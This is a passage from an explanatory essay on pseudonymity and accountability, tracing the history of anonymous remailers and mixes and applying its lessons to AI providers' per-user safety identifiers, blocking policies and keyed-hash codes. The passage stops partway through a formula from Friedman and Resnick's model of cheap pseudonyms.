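# Pseudonyms, Anonymous Remailers and Private but Accountable Use of AI Models

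## The problem of private but accountable use

Private but accountable use of an AI model means that the provider, the company that runs the model, can act against misuse without building a file on every ordinary user. For example, two people might open the same chatbot. One has found a lump in her neck and asks what it might be, what tests to expect, and whether her employer could find out. The other intends to kill his former partner and asks for help planning it. Both would prefer that nobody connect their questions to their names.

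What the provider needs to know to stop him depends on what he does. To refuse a blunt request, it needs only the request. But if he breaks the plan into questions that each look harmless, the provider has to know that they all come from one person. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. If the provider closes his account and he opens another, it needs a way to recognise him across accounts. And if he stops using the chatbot but goes ahead with the plan, the police need a name or an address.

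None of this requires the patient's name. But the provider cannot tell the patient from the plotter when they sign up, so it collects from both whatever information it uses to deal with the plotter.

### Who sees what

Up to four parties handle a request. The user writes it, and the provider runs the model and sends back the answer. Between them there may be an application developer, such as the maker of a tutoring app that runs on another company's model, or a proxy, or both. A proxy is a service that passes users' requests to a provider and removes details such as name and network address (the number other computers use to send a reply, which also reveals a rough location).

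When a user has a direct account, the provider can see who they are and what they ask. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with prompts and uploaded files. It also records the IP address, the time of each request and device details. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, which is governed by their contracts with the company. These customers include developers who use its API to send requests from their own software.

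When someone uses a model through an application, the developer knows the user, but the provider knows only the developer. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks developers to send a safety identifier with each request, a stable code for each end user. The developer makes the code by hashing a username or email address, or running it through a function that returns a scrambled string. OpenAI can then tell end users apart without receiving their names. Gateways, which pass requests from many applications to many providers, also send such codes to providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the recipients. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, its gateway incorporates the developer's code into a hashed identity when a provider requires one, and never forwards the original code.

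In the usual arrangements, then, the parties see roughly this:

| Party | Name | Payment | Network address | Prompt and reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, direct account | Yes | Yes | The user's | Yes |
| Application developer | Whatever its sign-up asks for | If it charges | The user's | Yes |
| Provider, behind an application | No, but often a code for each user | The developer's | The developer's server | Yes |
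| Proxy | Whatever its sign-up asks for | If it charges | The user's | Usually |
| Provider, behind a proxy | No, unless the prompt contains it | The proxy's | The proxy's | Yes |

The provider has both the prompt and the reply because it runs the model. The patient can therefore hide her name from the provider, but not her question. If she goes through an application or a proxy, the company that runs it has her name instead, and may have her question too. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers who write internet standards, classes such intermediaries as observers, which have at least tacit permission to handle the data but can still collect it and pass it on. A proxy therefore helps the patient only if it sees less than the provider would have seen, or if she has more reason to trust it than the provider.

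### Being known, and by whom

Cooper and colleagues define an *identity* as any set of attributes that singles a person out in some context. It need not include a name, so "the only dentist in the village" can be an identity. A *pseudonym* is a lasting identifier that ties a user's actions together without stating who the user is, such as the random code that a tutoring app attaches to everything one pupil asks. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) uses the word more loosely, for any identifier other than a real name, including a social security number, however well it hides its holder.

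Pseudonyms have long appealed to people who wanted privacy without unchecked abuse. May (1994), in *The Cyphernomicon*, a set of questions and answers for a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers, listed hit-and-run abuse among the drawbacks of anonymity. He saw such drawbacks as reasons to use pseudonyms where a pseudonym's reputation matters, since the holder then has something to lose. That works less well for a chatbot account, because someone plotting harm has no reputation there to protect and can switch accounts unless the provider makes new ones hard to get.

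A user is *anonymous* to an observer who cannot pick her out from a group of people who might have done the same thing. The patient is anonymous to the provider if her question arrives through a proxy, with no code attached and nothing in it that distinguishes her from the proxy's other customers. The people who might have sent the question are her *anonymity set*, which has 10,000 members if 10,000 customers used the proxy that evening. Both anonymity and the anonymity set depend on the observer. She may not be anonymous to the proxy, which has her network address and perhaps her payment details.

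The size of the set is a poor guide on its own. Danezis and Diaz (2008), in *A Survey of Anonymous Communication Channels*, compare two systems. In one there are two users, and an observer gives the first a 1-in-10 chance of having sent a message and the second a 9-in-10 chance. In the other there are 1,000 users. The first user again has a 1-in-10 chance, and everyone else has less than 1 in 1,000. Researchers often measure an observer's uncertainty by entropy,

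H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that user i sent the message. The quantity 2^H is then the number of equally likely suspects who would leave the observer just as unsure. For the two-user system H is about 0.47 bits, or 1.4 suspects. For the larger one it is about 9.4 bits, or roughly 690 suspects, if the other 999 users share the remaining probability equally. That sounds like a comfortable crowd, and for most of its members it is. Yet the user with the 1-in-10 chance remains more than a hundred times as likely as anyone else. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn about this case: a designer can raise the anonymity of a whole system as high as he likes without doing anything for its likely suspects. A patient with a rare disease is a likely suspect whenever somebody asks about that disease.

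*Unlinkability* means that an observer cannot tell whether two actions came from the same user. The patient might ask about the lump on Monday and about a biopsy on Thursday. These requests are unlinkable if the provider has no more reason to pair them with each other than to pair either with a stranger's request. According to Pfitzmann and Hansen, the probability that one person sent both should be close to 1/n, where n is the number of possible senders.

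A pseudonym gives up this property on purpose. This lets a provider see the plotter's harmless-looking questions together, but it also lets facts about the patient accumulate. An anonymity set can only shrink if the observer forgets nothing. If one of the patient's requests narrows 10,000 possible users to 200, and another fits only one in fifty of those, four people remain.

A *linkage attack* matches pseudonymous or anonymous records to each other, or to a named person, by their contents. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a website without logins whose operator identifies its visitors by comparing its logs with those of a site that has logins. Pfitzmann and Hansen's older definitions of anonymity and pseudonymity all assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the content of a message. An AI provider, however, sees the content, and people put their jobs, towns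 and diagnoses into their prompts. The definitions still hold, but a scheme that satisfies them under that assumption may protect an AI user much less than it seems to.

### Limiting, excluding and identifying

Accountability also has three parts, and a scheme can provide one without the others. *Limiting* means capping a user's activity, *excluding* means keeping the user out, and *identifying* means learning who the user is.

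Suppose a public library gives each cardholder twenty metal tokens a month, and an AI provider answers one request per token. The librarian checks the card and records that the cardholder has collected that month's tokens. The tokens are unmarked, so neither the library nor the provider can tell from a token who asked which question. Nobody gets more than twenty answers unless other cardholders give them tokens. This limits use without revealing names to the provider, but it also means that the provider can't refuse a person's next token after an appalling request, because the token looks like everybody else's. Such a cap hampers misuse that needs volume, such as sending thousands of fraudulent messages, but it would do little to stop someone plotting a crime who may need only a dozen answers.

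To exclude him, the provider has to recognise him, but it still does not need his name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how this works for applications. When OpenAI is highly confident that a request broke its policies, it blocks the request's safety identifier, and all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail. Only the developer can connect the identifier to an account. However, a blocked user may sign up to the application again and receive a new identifier. OpenAI asks developers to prevent this and reminds them that repeated violations can cause the whole organisation to lose access. It also says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which is hard on anyone it blocks by mistake.

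A provider that cannot single out one user can punish only a group. Requests that reach a provider through OpenRouter without a user code all share one account-level identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone on the account. Cooper and colleagues describe an older form of the problem, in which a website blocks a network address because of one abuser and shuts out the other people who share it. Innocent people in the patient's anonymity set may likewise lose access when another member misbehaves. Giving each person a pseudonym avoids this, but it links that person's requests to one another.

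A provider can fail to exclude a banned user even when it asks its users for names. After the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged the perpetrator's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers had then examined the account, and OpenAI had banned it in June 2025. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so the company did not go to the police. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company found the second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

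Two things went wrong there, and more identity data would have helped with at most one of them. A stronger link between accounts might have exposed the second account earlier. But the decision not to call the police depended on a threshold for judging risk. O'Leary writes that under the criteria OpenAI has since adopted, it would have referred the account banned in June 2025.

Identifying the user is the grade that has consequences outside the service. A real case resembles the plotter's. According to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he had used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend, and a court sentenced him in August 2026 after a plea deal. A cap or ban could not have brought him before a court. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and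 credible risk of harm to others, and that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for its figure, so it is hard to say whether 200 in a quarter is many or few.

Besides the referrals that providers make, governments also request user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A provider that holds names can identify a patient as easily as someone plotting a crime, and governments, as well as the provider, have a say in who is identified.

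Pfitzmann and Hansen describe two arrangements between anonymity and identification that hold a pseudonymous person to account. The holder can attach enough money to the pseudonym to cover any claims against it. Or an "identity broker" can check the holder's civil identity once, vouch for the pseudonym, and disclose the proof only under conditions that everyone knows beforehand. A deposit suits unpaid bills and perhaps spam, but it can't make up for a killing. With a broker, the holder can still be identified when the conditions are met, but the provider doesn't keep the name. This arrangement depends on who sets the conditions for disclosure and whether the broker keeps to them.

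Operators of remailers, servers that forwarded email after removing the sender's identifying details, faced the same demand. People harmed by an anonymous message wanted its sender stopped or named, and the operator sometimes held the only record of the sender's identity. As Danezis and Diaz point out, courts could compel even an honest operator to reveal any records he had. Keeping fewer records therefore protected the service as well as its users.

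## How anonymous remailers worked and how they were abused

### A server with a table of names

Johan Helsingius, a computer consultant in Helsinki, started the best-known remailer, anon.penet.fi, in 1993 and ran it in his spare time. A user sent a message to the server, which replaced the sender's name and address with a code such as an144108 and forwarded the message to a person or a newsgroup (a public discussion board on Usenet, which predates the web). Anyone could reply to the code, and the server used a table that paired every code with a real email address to pass the reply on. The service was free and needed no special software. When it closed, it had over half a million users and carried 7,500 messages a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Figure Pulls Plug on His Anonymity Service* (1996).

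The codes were pseudonyms, and Helsingius or anyone else who got hold of the table linking codes to addresses could look up the address behind each one. Mazières and Kaashoek (1998), who ran a later service at MIT, point out in *The Design, Implementation and Operation of an Email Pseudonym Server* that the messages also travelled unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could identify users without the table. They add that Helsingius kept abuse down by restricting the size and number of messages and delaying them by several days, which made the service less useful to everyone.

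The first legal demand that exposed a user came in February 1995. According to *The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (Newman, 1996), a chronology Newman kept on the web at the time, a lawyer for the church told the Helsinki police that a user had stolen a file from one of its computers. The police obtained a search warrant, and on 8 February Helsingius gave them the address behind the pseudonym an144108, an alumni account at the California Institute of Technology. Private investigators for the church went to the institute the same day. It refused to tell them whose account it was, but it did tell the Los Angeles police. Identifying the user therefore took only two records, one linking the pseudonym to the address and one linking the address to a person.

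The second demand, in 1996, concerned church documents that someone had posted to newsgroups. Helsingius argued that the Finnish constitution protected confidential messages, and that the police could not override that protection while investigating a minor offence. On 22 August the Helsinki District Court ruled against him. Its reasons appear in Helsingius's press release *Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case* (1996): a witness may not withhold what he knows, and the law does not protect messages sent to a public newsgroup. An appeal court suspended the order on 20 September, but by then he had closed the service. (The release mentions one user, while Newman lists two.)

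Accounts differ on why he closed it. An Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, *Child Porn Allegations Prompt Closing of 'Remailer'* (1996), attributed the closure to an article in the British newspaper The Observer, which had accused him of handling most of the internet's child pornography. The Finnish police found that claim groundless. According to *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996), his announcement of 30 August, a police sergeant confirmed that the server had been unable to transmit pictures for a year. Helsingius told the Los Angeles Times that the article had nothing to do with his decision. He said that after the ruling, suspicion of even a minor crime would be enough to make him reveal a sender, and he would be in court all the time. The ruling seems the better explanation, because it threatened the anonymity of everyone in the table. But he also complained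 in the announcement that three years of unjustified accusations had affected his job and his private life.

### Mixes and the remailers built on them

A design that needed no such table had existed since 1981. Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, described a computer called a *mix*, which takes in encrypted messages and sends them out in such a way that nobody watching can match what goes in with what comes out. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. To send message M to address A, the sender locks M with the recipient's key Kₐ, attaches the address, and locks the whole thing with the mix's key K₁. The mix opens the outer layer and forwards what is inside:

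K₁(R₁, Kₐ(R₀, M), A) → Kₐ(R₀, M), A.

R₀ and R₁ are long random strings. Without R₁, an observer could encrypt each outgoing item with the mix's public key and see which incoming item it matched. The mix also accepts only items of one size and sorts them in batches before sending them, so that an observer can't match them by length or order. It discards duplicates because an attacker could otherwise submit a copy of someone's message and look for the output that appeared twice.

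The operator of a single mix can still link each sender to a recipient. Chaum therefore proposed a cascade, a series of mixes with a layer of encryption for each. One honest operator is enough to hide the link.

He also worked out how an organisation that deals with its clients under pseudonyms could unmask one of them without exposing the rest. Each applicant wraps a proposed pseudonym in a layer for every mix and submits it with the application. The organisation sends the wrapped pseudonyms of accepted applicants through the cascade, and the last mix publishes the pseudonyms in an order that doesn't reveal whose they are. If a client later fails to pay, each mix in turn releases the random string it removed from that client's item. Anyone can then rebuild the layers and find the matching application. But every mix has to take part, so a single operator can protect the defaulter by refusing.

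Two programmers, Eric Hughes and Hal Finney, wrote the first remailers of this kind. People called them cypherpunk remailers, after the mailing list that circulated the code, and later type 1. A sender wrapped a message in layers for several remailers. Each operator could reveal only where a message had come from and where it had gone next, and there was no table to seize. But these remailers were a weak version of a mix. As Danezis and Diaz explain, they did nothing to hide a message's size, which an observer could use to follow the message across the network.

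Mixmaster, or type 2, dates from 1995 and closed much of that gap by making all messages the same size, rejecting repeats and shuffling the order more thoroughly. An operator still knew the previous and next stop, but outsiders learned much less by watching. They could still attack the batch itself. An attacker waits until a mix is empty, lets in the one message he wants to trace and fills the rest of the batch with his own, so the apparent anonymity set contains only one message he didn't write. When the mix sends out the batch, he can identify that message because he recognises all the others.

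Mixmaster's users could not receive replies through it. In its later version, the sender computed a check value from the whole message and put it in the instructions for the remailers, so that they could detect tampering. Nobody could compute this value for a reply that someone else had yet to write. A Mixmaster message was therefore anonymous in the strict sense, with no lasting name that a recipient could reply to or learn to ignore.

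### A pseudonym without a table

Mazières and Kaashoek wanted to give people lasting pseudonyms that anyone could write to from an ordinary mail program, without keeping a table like Helsingius's. Their server, nym.alias.net, opened in June 1996. For each pseudonym, or *nym*, it stored a public key, some settings and a *reply block*, a set of nested directions for reaching the holder. The holder signed outgoing mail with the matching private key and usually sent it through a chain of remailers, so the server could check that the mail came from the nym's holder without knowing who that was.

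Suppose the patient with the lump in her neck wants to write to a cancer newsgroup under a nym and receive answers. She picks two type 1 remailers, one at a Dutch internet company and one at an American university, and builds the reply block from the inside out:

inner = U(her real address, key 1)

outer = D(the university remailer's address, key 2, inner)

reply block = the Dutch remailer's address, key 3, outer

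U(…) marks contents that only the university remailer can open, and D(…) marks contents that only the Dutch one can open. She gives the reply block to the nym server. When someone writes to her nym, the server encrypts the letter with the nym's public key, adds a layer with key 3 and sends it to the Dutch remailer together with the outer package. The Dutch remailer opens the package, finds the university's address and key 2, adds a layer with key 2 and sends the letter on with the inner package. The university remailer opens the inner package, finds her address and key 1, adds the last layer and delivers the letter. She made all three keys, so she can remove every layer. The instructions also specify a random delay of up to an hour at each stop.

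The operators along the way can see the following:

| Operator | Gets the letter from | Passes it to | Knows the nym | Knows her address | Can read the letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nym server | Her correspondent | Dutch remailer | Yes | No | Yes, as it arrives |
| Dutch remailer | Nym server | University remailer | No | No | No |
| University remailer | Dutch remailer | Her | No | Yes | No |

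To trace the nym to the patient, an investigator would have to take the reply block to the Dutch operator, have him open the outer package, and then take the inner one to the university. This would work even if neither operator had kept logs, because the route is in the reply block and their private keys open it. The reply block was also a weakness, because the same encrypted block crossed the network every time the nym received mail. An attacker who copied it could send a flood of messages along the route and watch where they went. Cautious users could give a newsgroup as the final address instead of their own. The newsgroup's messages went to so many machines that the reply block alone did not identify anyone.

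Mazières and Kaashoek knew they were giving up the ability to identify their users, even when they might want to. When a teenager who sounded very distressed discussed suicide in a newsgroup under a nym, they had no way to identify the teenager.

Over 18 months the server had between 2,000 and 3,000 active accounts, which received over 1,000 messages a day and sent, by the operators' estimate, more than 500. The operators also surveyed their users and got over 200 replies. People in countries with oppressive governments used nyms to make political statements and to hide whom they wrote to. Others used them to write about alcoholism, depression or belonging to a sexual minority, and a few had used them to report illegal activities. Some worried about old newsgroup posts, and one described a job interview at which a candidate's posts came up. A small minority mentioned uses such as software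 piracy and writing viruses. A surprisingly large number didn't need the privacy and just wanted a free email address. The survey can't show how common abuse was because, as the operators noted, abusers had little incentive to answer it.

### Abuse and its remedies

The server's daily limit was there before any abuse. Because the server could not tell where a reply block led, a user could register two that both pointed back to the nym itself. Every message would then turn into two, then four, then eight. To stop this, the software kept a running count for each nym. By the formula that Mazières and Kaashoek give, a message of B bytes to a nym with C reply blocks raised the count by

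C × ⌈B / 32K⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the count passed 512 within a day, the server disabled the account, and the holder had to wait a day and send a signed message to restore it. With two looping reply blocks and short messages, the count reaches 510 after eight rounds, and the ninth shuts the account down.

Nobody ever tried the loop, but the limit proved useful against other abuse. Someone mailed a pyramid scheme to tens of thousands of people, and so many of them sent angry replies that the account was disabled. Later complaints bounced with the notice "account disabled", which probably made it look as if the operators had shut it down themselves. Some weeks later a user clogged the server with outgoing messages of 25 megabytes each, so the operators began to count outgoing mail too, once for every recipient. A single message of that size counts as 800 units, which now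 exceeds the limit. However, the limit also let anyone disable a stranger's nym by flooding it with mail.

To limit floods aimed at the server itself, Mazières and Kaashoek counted the messages from each sender. A file of these counts would have been a list of likely users that could have been copied or leaked, so they kept the counts only in the machine's working memory and let them decay over time. A sender who went over the quota got a temporary error, so a burst of legitimate mail was delayed but not lost. They found these limits quite effective. Floods are also hard to hide, because even without logs an operator can see which site has twenty connections open.

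Another attacker used the server's automatic help address, which answered every message with a copy of the instructions. He forged hundreds of requests from people he disliked, and the server flooded those people with help files. The operators had no logs and could not tell who was doing it, so they changed the program to include each request's headers in the reply. The headers show where a message entered the network, so the victims could complain to the administrators of the machines the forgeries came from. The attacks subsided soon afterwards.

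A user could also misuse a reply block by pointing it at someone else's address and subscribing the nym to busy mailing lists. The victim would then receive a stream of encrypted mail without knowing where it came from. To prevent this, the server sent a random code through each new reply block and activated the block only when someone answered. The check was incomplete because a user with several reply blocks had to confirm only one of them, but it also seems to have slowed down someone who had just opened about 80 accounts with a single key. The paper describing the server suggested two further defenses in case people automated account creation. The server could show the code as a picture that software could not read, or require *hash cash*, a small computation that uses the sender's processor time.

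The worst trouble came from spam that never passed through the nym.alias.net server. Someone, apparently trying to drive customers away from internet companies that tolerated spam, posted articles under those customers' addresses in newsgroups where spammers collected addresses. He used remailers and the server's newsgroup gateway. The customers received a flood of spam, and once they worked out why, they turned on the remailer operators, some of whom gave up. People telephoned the technical contact for the MIT network at home in the middle of the night. The operators stopped anonymous articles from carrying a false sender address, so the attacker posted long lists of addresses in the text instead. The operators did not want to censor these lists, so they posted even more addresses that did not exist, and eventually he stopped.

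Mazières and Kaashoek suspected that the real target might have been the remailers. One of the loudest critics often published private information about people he disliked, and anonymous writers often attacked him for it. He demanded that the server block every article containing his address, supposedly to reduce his spam, but this would also have blocked the anonymous writers' replies to him. Mazières and Kaashoek admit that they can't prove a motive, but they conclude that anonymous services face more serious attempts to silence their users than to expose them, and that one of the most effective ways to silence users is to abuse a service until its operator gives up. Some remailers did close under complaints, which supports the second conclusion whatever the attacker wanted. The first conclusion is harder to accept in general, because the largest service stopped over a demand to expose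 a user.

Harassment was a smaller problem than the nym server's operators had expected. They had built a system that let people block all further anonymous mail to their own address, and were ready to add it to the server, but in two years they never had to. Their Mixmaster remailer, which ran on the same machine, attracted considerably more abuse. It handled over 500 messages a day, about as many as the nyms sent, so volume alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The operators give two reasons. Nyms were more complicated to use, although good software for them existed by then. They were also less useful for harassment, because a reader could set a mail or news program to ignore one nym and still see everybody else's messages. For the same reason, the operators never closed an account over what its holder wrote, since an obnoxious user without a nym would post in some way that was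 harder to filter. This evidence comes from one machine, without published counts of complaints, and nobody can tell how much each reason contributed. Still, filtering by pseudonym would make harassment less effective elsewhere too, provided that somebody is in a position to filter.

The nym server's operators had feared child pornography most. Someone allegedly posted some from a nym, and the FBI sent a subpoena. The operators handed over the nym's reply block, which could help only if the FBI used it to subpoena the remailers along the route. The agents did not seize equipment, ask for logs or press them to shut down. Helsingius, in the same position, had a name or at least an address to give. Esther Dyson, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, told the Los Angeles Times that accountability ultimately requires access to somebody's identity. The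 nym server is evidence against her claim for floods, spam and insults. She had a point about serious crime, because the operators complied in full and may still have given the FBI nothing that led to a person.

### What carries over to AI models

Most of these remedies depended on the recipient, who could block the sender of an abusive email or complain, and had the email as evidence. When the man planning to kill his former partner asks a chatbot for help, the answer goes to him. She has no message to block and doesn't know there is anything to report. Danezis and Diaz suggest that a nym server could give each new nym a small quota and raise it as long as no one reports abuse. On a chatbot, that rule would raise the man's quota, because nobody who sees his conversations has a reason to report them. Some misuse reaches its victims, such as a fraudulent email written by a model, but the recipient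 can't tell which model wrote it, let alone which account was used. An AI provider therefore has to find most misuse itself or learn of it after the harm is done.

An AI provider can normally read both the prompt and the answer, so it can refuse a request without knowing who sent it. A remailer operator was less able to do this, because a remailer can forward a message without anyone reading it, and most operators in a chain could not have read the message if they had tried.

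Mazières and Kaashoek ruled out this kind of filtering, and some of their reasons apply to AI better than others. They wrote that checking messages by hand took too much work and required judgements that administrators were not competent to make. Software can now do much of the checking, but the hard judgements remain, as OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account shows. Mazières and Kaashoek also expected abusers to learn what a filter detected and work around it, as people can still do by splitting a plan into harmless-looking questions. Their most distinctive worry was that filters invite abuse, because people will provoke an operator into adopting a rule that silences someone else. That made sense for public newsgroups, but a chatbot's refusal doesn't deprive anyone of an audience, although a clumsy filter still turns away people with good reasons to ask. Finally, they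 feared that under American law an operator who censored some messages would become liable for the rest. That argument concerned operators who carried other people's words, so it fits poorly when a company's own model writes the reply.

Counting in memory also works well for AI models, but only to prevent overload. A proxy or a provider can limit floods of requests with counters that it never writes to disk. Mazières and Kaashoek claimed only that recent history may be enough to prevent overload. Such counters cannot connect a dozen questions spread over three weeks.

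In one respect an AI service has an easier task than a nym server. Mail can arrive at any time, so the server had to store a route back to each user, and the FBI could ask for it. A chatbot replies within moments. Danezis and Diaz note that web proxies can delete all record of a request within seconds of passing on the reply. A proxy for AI requests can do the same, and would then have no reply block to hand over. But chatbot users will not wait an hour for a mix to collect a batch. Danezis and Diaz describe how onion routing, which sends web traffic through a chain of relays, dropped nearly all mixing for speed and became easier to trace as a result.

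People who abuse a service in order to get it closed are mainly a danger to proxies. A proxy that hides its users from the provider is in the same position as the remailers were. Someone who wanted to shut it down could send prohibited requests through it until the provider cut off everyone who used it. Mazières and Kaashoek once did something similar to a remailer by accident. They had set up decoy accounts that slowed down all mail from anyone who wrote to them, since only spammers were likely to do so. When someone wrote to a decoy through a remailer, the server began to delay the mail of everyone who used that remailer, so they switched the mechanism off.

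Giving each user a pseudonym avoids this. The nym server is an encouraging precedent, because it singled out troublesome users for two years without knowing who any of them were. But a chatbot has no readers who can ignore a troublesome user, so the provider has to refuse to serve him. Mazières and Kaashoek never closed a nym for its content, so hardly anyone needed a replacement and they could let people open nyms freely. If a provider blocks a code such as OpenAI's safety identifier, however, its holder has good reason to get another. Chaum's remedy was to make applicants identify themselves, so that the organisation can give each of them only one pseudonym, while the mixes still keep it from learning which one belongs to whom.

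## Attaching a pseudonym to each user's requests

Application developers today attach codes to the requests they send to AI providers for their users. These codes are much simpler pseudonyms than Chaum's. OpenAI's code, the safety identifier, replaced an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. Anthropic has an equivalent field, user_id, which it may use to help detect abuse. It asks developers to fill the field with a random or hashed value and to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers.

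The provider relies on the developer to use the code consistently. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them, and it does not carry them over between its interfaces. If an application offers both typed and spoken conversation, its developer has to send the same code with both, or one person will appear to be two different users.

### One abuser among 10,000 users

OpenAI can act against a single code in two steps. If it suspects a violation, it first holds back the text, which normally appears as the model writes it, and runs further checks. The text starts to appear only if the answer passes. The second step is to block the code, which OpenAI cannot currently undo. The developer's whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. For now, OpenAI says it may restrict or block codes over risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so the man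 planning to kill his former partner would probably not trigger these steps.

Suppose a tutoring application has 10,000 users, and one of them keeps asking for dangerous biological information. If the developer sends no codes, OpenAI sees a single customer with a growing number of high-risk requests. It returns an error and emails the developer a warning. The developer then has to find the abuser in its own records, usually within seven days. If it fails and the requests continue, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5, and the other 9,999 users lose their tutor too.

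If the developer does send codes, OpenAI can delay and then block the abuser's requests without affecting the other 9,999 users, much as readers of a newsgroup could ignore one nym.

But if a blocked user opens five more accounts and each is blocked too, OpenAI will have six blocked codes from the same application. It can't tell whether they belong to one person or six, and the violations count against the developer either way. The codes therefore protect other users only if the application makes it hard for blocked users to open new accounts.

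Mistakes are also awkward to correct. If the checks wrongly flag one user in 5,000, two innocent users of this application will be permanently blocked. The developer makes the codes, so it could give these two users new ones, but that would look the same to OpenAI as helping an abuser back in.

Gateways add another party that has to handle the code properly. If one provider fails and Vercel's gateway tries another, it sends the same code to both. OpenRouter lets organisations register and deactivate their users' codes, but deactivating a code does not stop requests that carry it. A developer who wants to exclude someone has to do it in the application.

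### Why a hashed email address hides little

OpenAI and Vercel both suggest hashing a username or email address before sending it. A hash function always turns the same input into the same output, and nobody can practically run it backwards. But an attacker doesn't need to, because he can guess the input. Anyone who has the codes and a list of email addresses can hash every address and look for matches. For a list of 5 billion addresses and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second, this takes

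5,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 5 seconds.

Checking on one person takes a single hash. If the patient with the lump in her neck signed up to a health application with her work email address, and the provider's records leaked, her employer could hash that address and find everything she had asked. A plain hash of an email address can therefore identify someone, so it doesn't fit Vercel's claim that the identifier lets providers link a request to a user without receiving anything that identifies that person. OpenAI's other suggestion, to hash an internal account number, is safer because the number means little to anyone without the developer's user list.

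A plain hash can also link a person's use of different applications, even if nobody tries to recover the address. If the health application and a tutoring application hash the patient's address with the same common function, the provider receives the same code from both.

The repair is a keyed hash. The developer generates a long random secret k, keeps it on its own servers and calculates

code = HMAC(k, user ID),

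where HMAC is a standard method of mixing a secret key into a hash. The patient still gets the same code every time, so the provider can monitor her requests as before. But a list of addresses is now useless without k. If k has 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10²² years. Two applications with different keys also send different codes for the same person.

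The developer still needs to be able to find the user behind a code when OpenAI notifies it about one, and it can do this by running its user list through the same calculation. The key and the user list together can therefore be used to link codes to users, as Helsingius's table could, and anyone who steals them or obtains a court order for them can name the users. A developer could instead store a random code beside each account, which protects equally well against guessing but leaves an actual table to protect.

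### How much one pseudonym should cover

A developer can put more than a user ID into the calculation. For example,

code = HMAC(k, user ID, provider, month)

gives the patient a different code at each provider and a new one every month. The choice of what to include determines which of her requests a provider can connect and how far a block reaches.

| One code for each | What the provider can connect | What a block stops | What happens to the user's privacy |
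| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person at a provider | Requests through every application | All use of that provider | Questions about health, work and school end up in one record |
| Person in an application | Requests through that application | Use of that application | The record grows for as long as the account lasts |
| Person in an application, per month | One month's requests | Use until the month ends | The record starts afresh every month |
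| Session | One sitting | The rest of the sitting | Little accumulates, unless the prompts reveal who she is |

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe the same trade-off for online communities. They call the set of activities that share one identifier an arena. In a broader arena, a bad reputation follows a person to more places, and others have more history to judge that person by. But a broader arena also links activities that people want to keep separate. A member of an Alcoholics Anonymous group may not want his comments there linked to what he writes elsewhere, and someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys has reason to use two names.

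A code per session completely hides the pattern of the man who spreads a dozen harmless-looking questions over three weeks. A code per application reveals it if he stays with one application, and a code per provider reveals it even if he moves between applications. With monthly codes, the three weeks fit into a 30-day month only if he starts in the first ten days, so there is a two in three chance that his questions fall under two codes.

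A narrow scope benefits the patient for the same reason. In the earlier example, two linked requests narrowed 10,000 possible users to four. If the two requests carry different codes and nothing in them reveals the connection, each narrows the possible users only to 200, and the provider cannot combine them.

When a user's code changes each month, the developer can still keep a blocked abuser out, because it knows which account the blocked code belonged to and can close that account. Monthly codes make it somewhat harder for the provider to see patterns that develop slowly, but they need not make blocking less effective if the developer cooperates. OpenAI suggests session codes for people who try a product without logging in. Blocking one of these codes has almost no effect, because the person can start another session.

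A code per provider is harder to arrange than the other three, because somebody has to recognise the same person in different applications. Plain hashes of email addresses make this possible by accident. To match users deliberately, the applications would have to share a key or rely on a common party that knows their users, and that party would hold a more revealing record than any single application does.

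### Why cheap pseudonyms are a problem

A blocked user can return by opening a new account. Ford and Strauss, researchers at MIT, argue that failures of accountability online usually come from how easily people can discard an identity, rather than from anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee gets one online persona.

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much a community loses when people can easily get new identities. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done.

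If players can't change names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round, and this is enough to keep nearly everyone honest. The average gain per round is then close to 1. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The community can discourage this only by making life as a newcomer unpleasant, so established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a history of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. In a large population with occasional mistakes, the average gain falls to

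1 − α/(2 − α).

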